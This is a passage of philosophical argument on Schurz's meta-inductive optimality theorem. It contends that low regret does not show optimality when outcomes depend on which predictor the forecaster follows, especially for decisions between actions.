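### What remains of optimality in every environment

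Schurz's *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) states its optimality result "for every possible event sequence and candidate pool" and says that it holds even in adversarial environments. This is correct if it means that the meta-inductivist's loss rate approaches that of the predictor with the best actual record. But the result doesn't rule out that she could have done better by following another predictor from the start, as she could have in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

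Sterkenburg describes regret against a predictor as regret "for not having mimicked" it from the start. This fits his framework, in which a game consists of a pool of predictors and a fixed history of events. If the history depends on the forecaster, two forecasters with different policies are no longer playing the same game, so the theorem can't be used to compare them.

The difference matters most for decisions. Schurz says the theorem applies equally to games in which people choose actions, because choosing an action amounts to predicting that it will be the most successful. But actions often change what happens next, and people usually choose between them by asking what each would lead to. The impossibility result shows that no method, including meta-induction, can be optimal by that standard in every environment.

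Schurz could reply that Hume's problem is about events such as the sun rising and bread nourishing us, which don't depend on whose forecast anyone follows. It is very plausible that they don't, but we know this from experience. The meta-inductivist has to assume that her reliance on a predictor doesn't change the outcomes if she is to conclude from low regret that she could not have done much better by trusting someone else. This is a broader version of the independence assumption that led Schurz to reject randomised forecasting.
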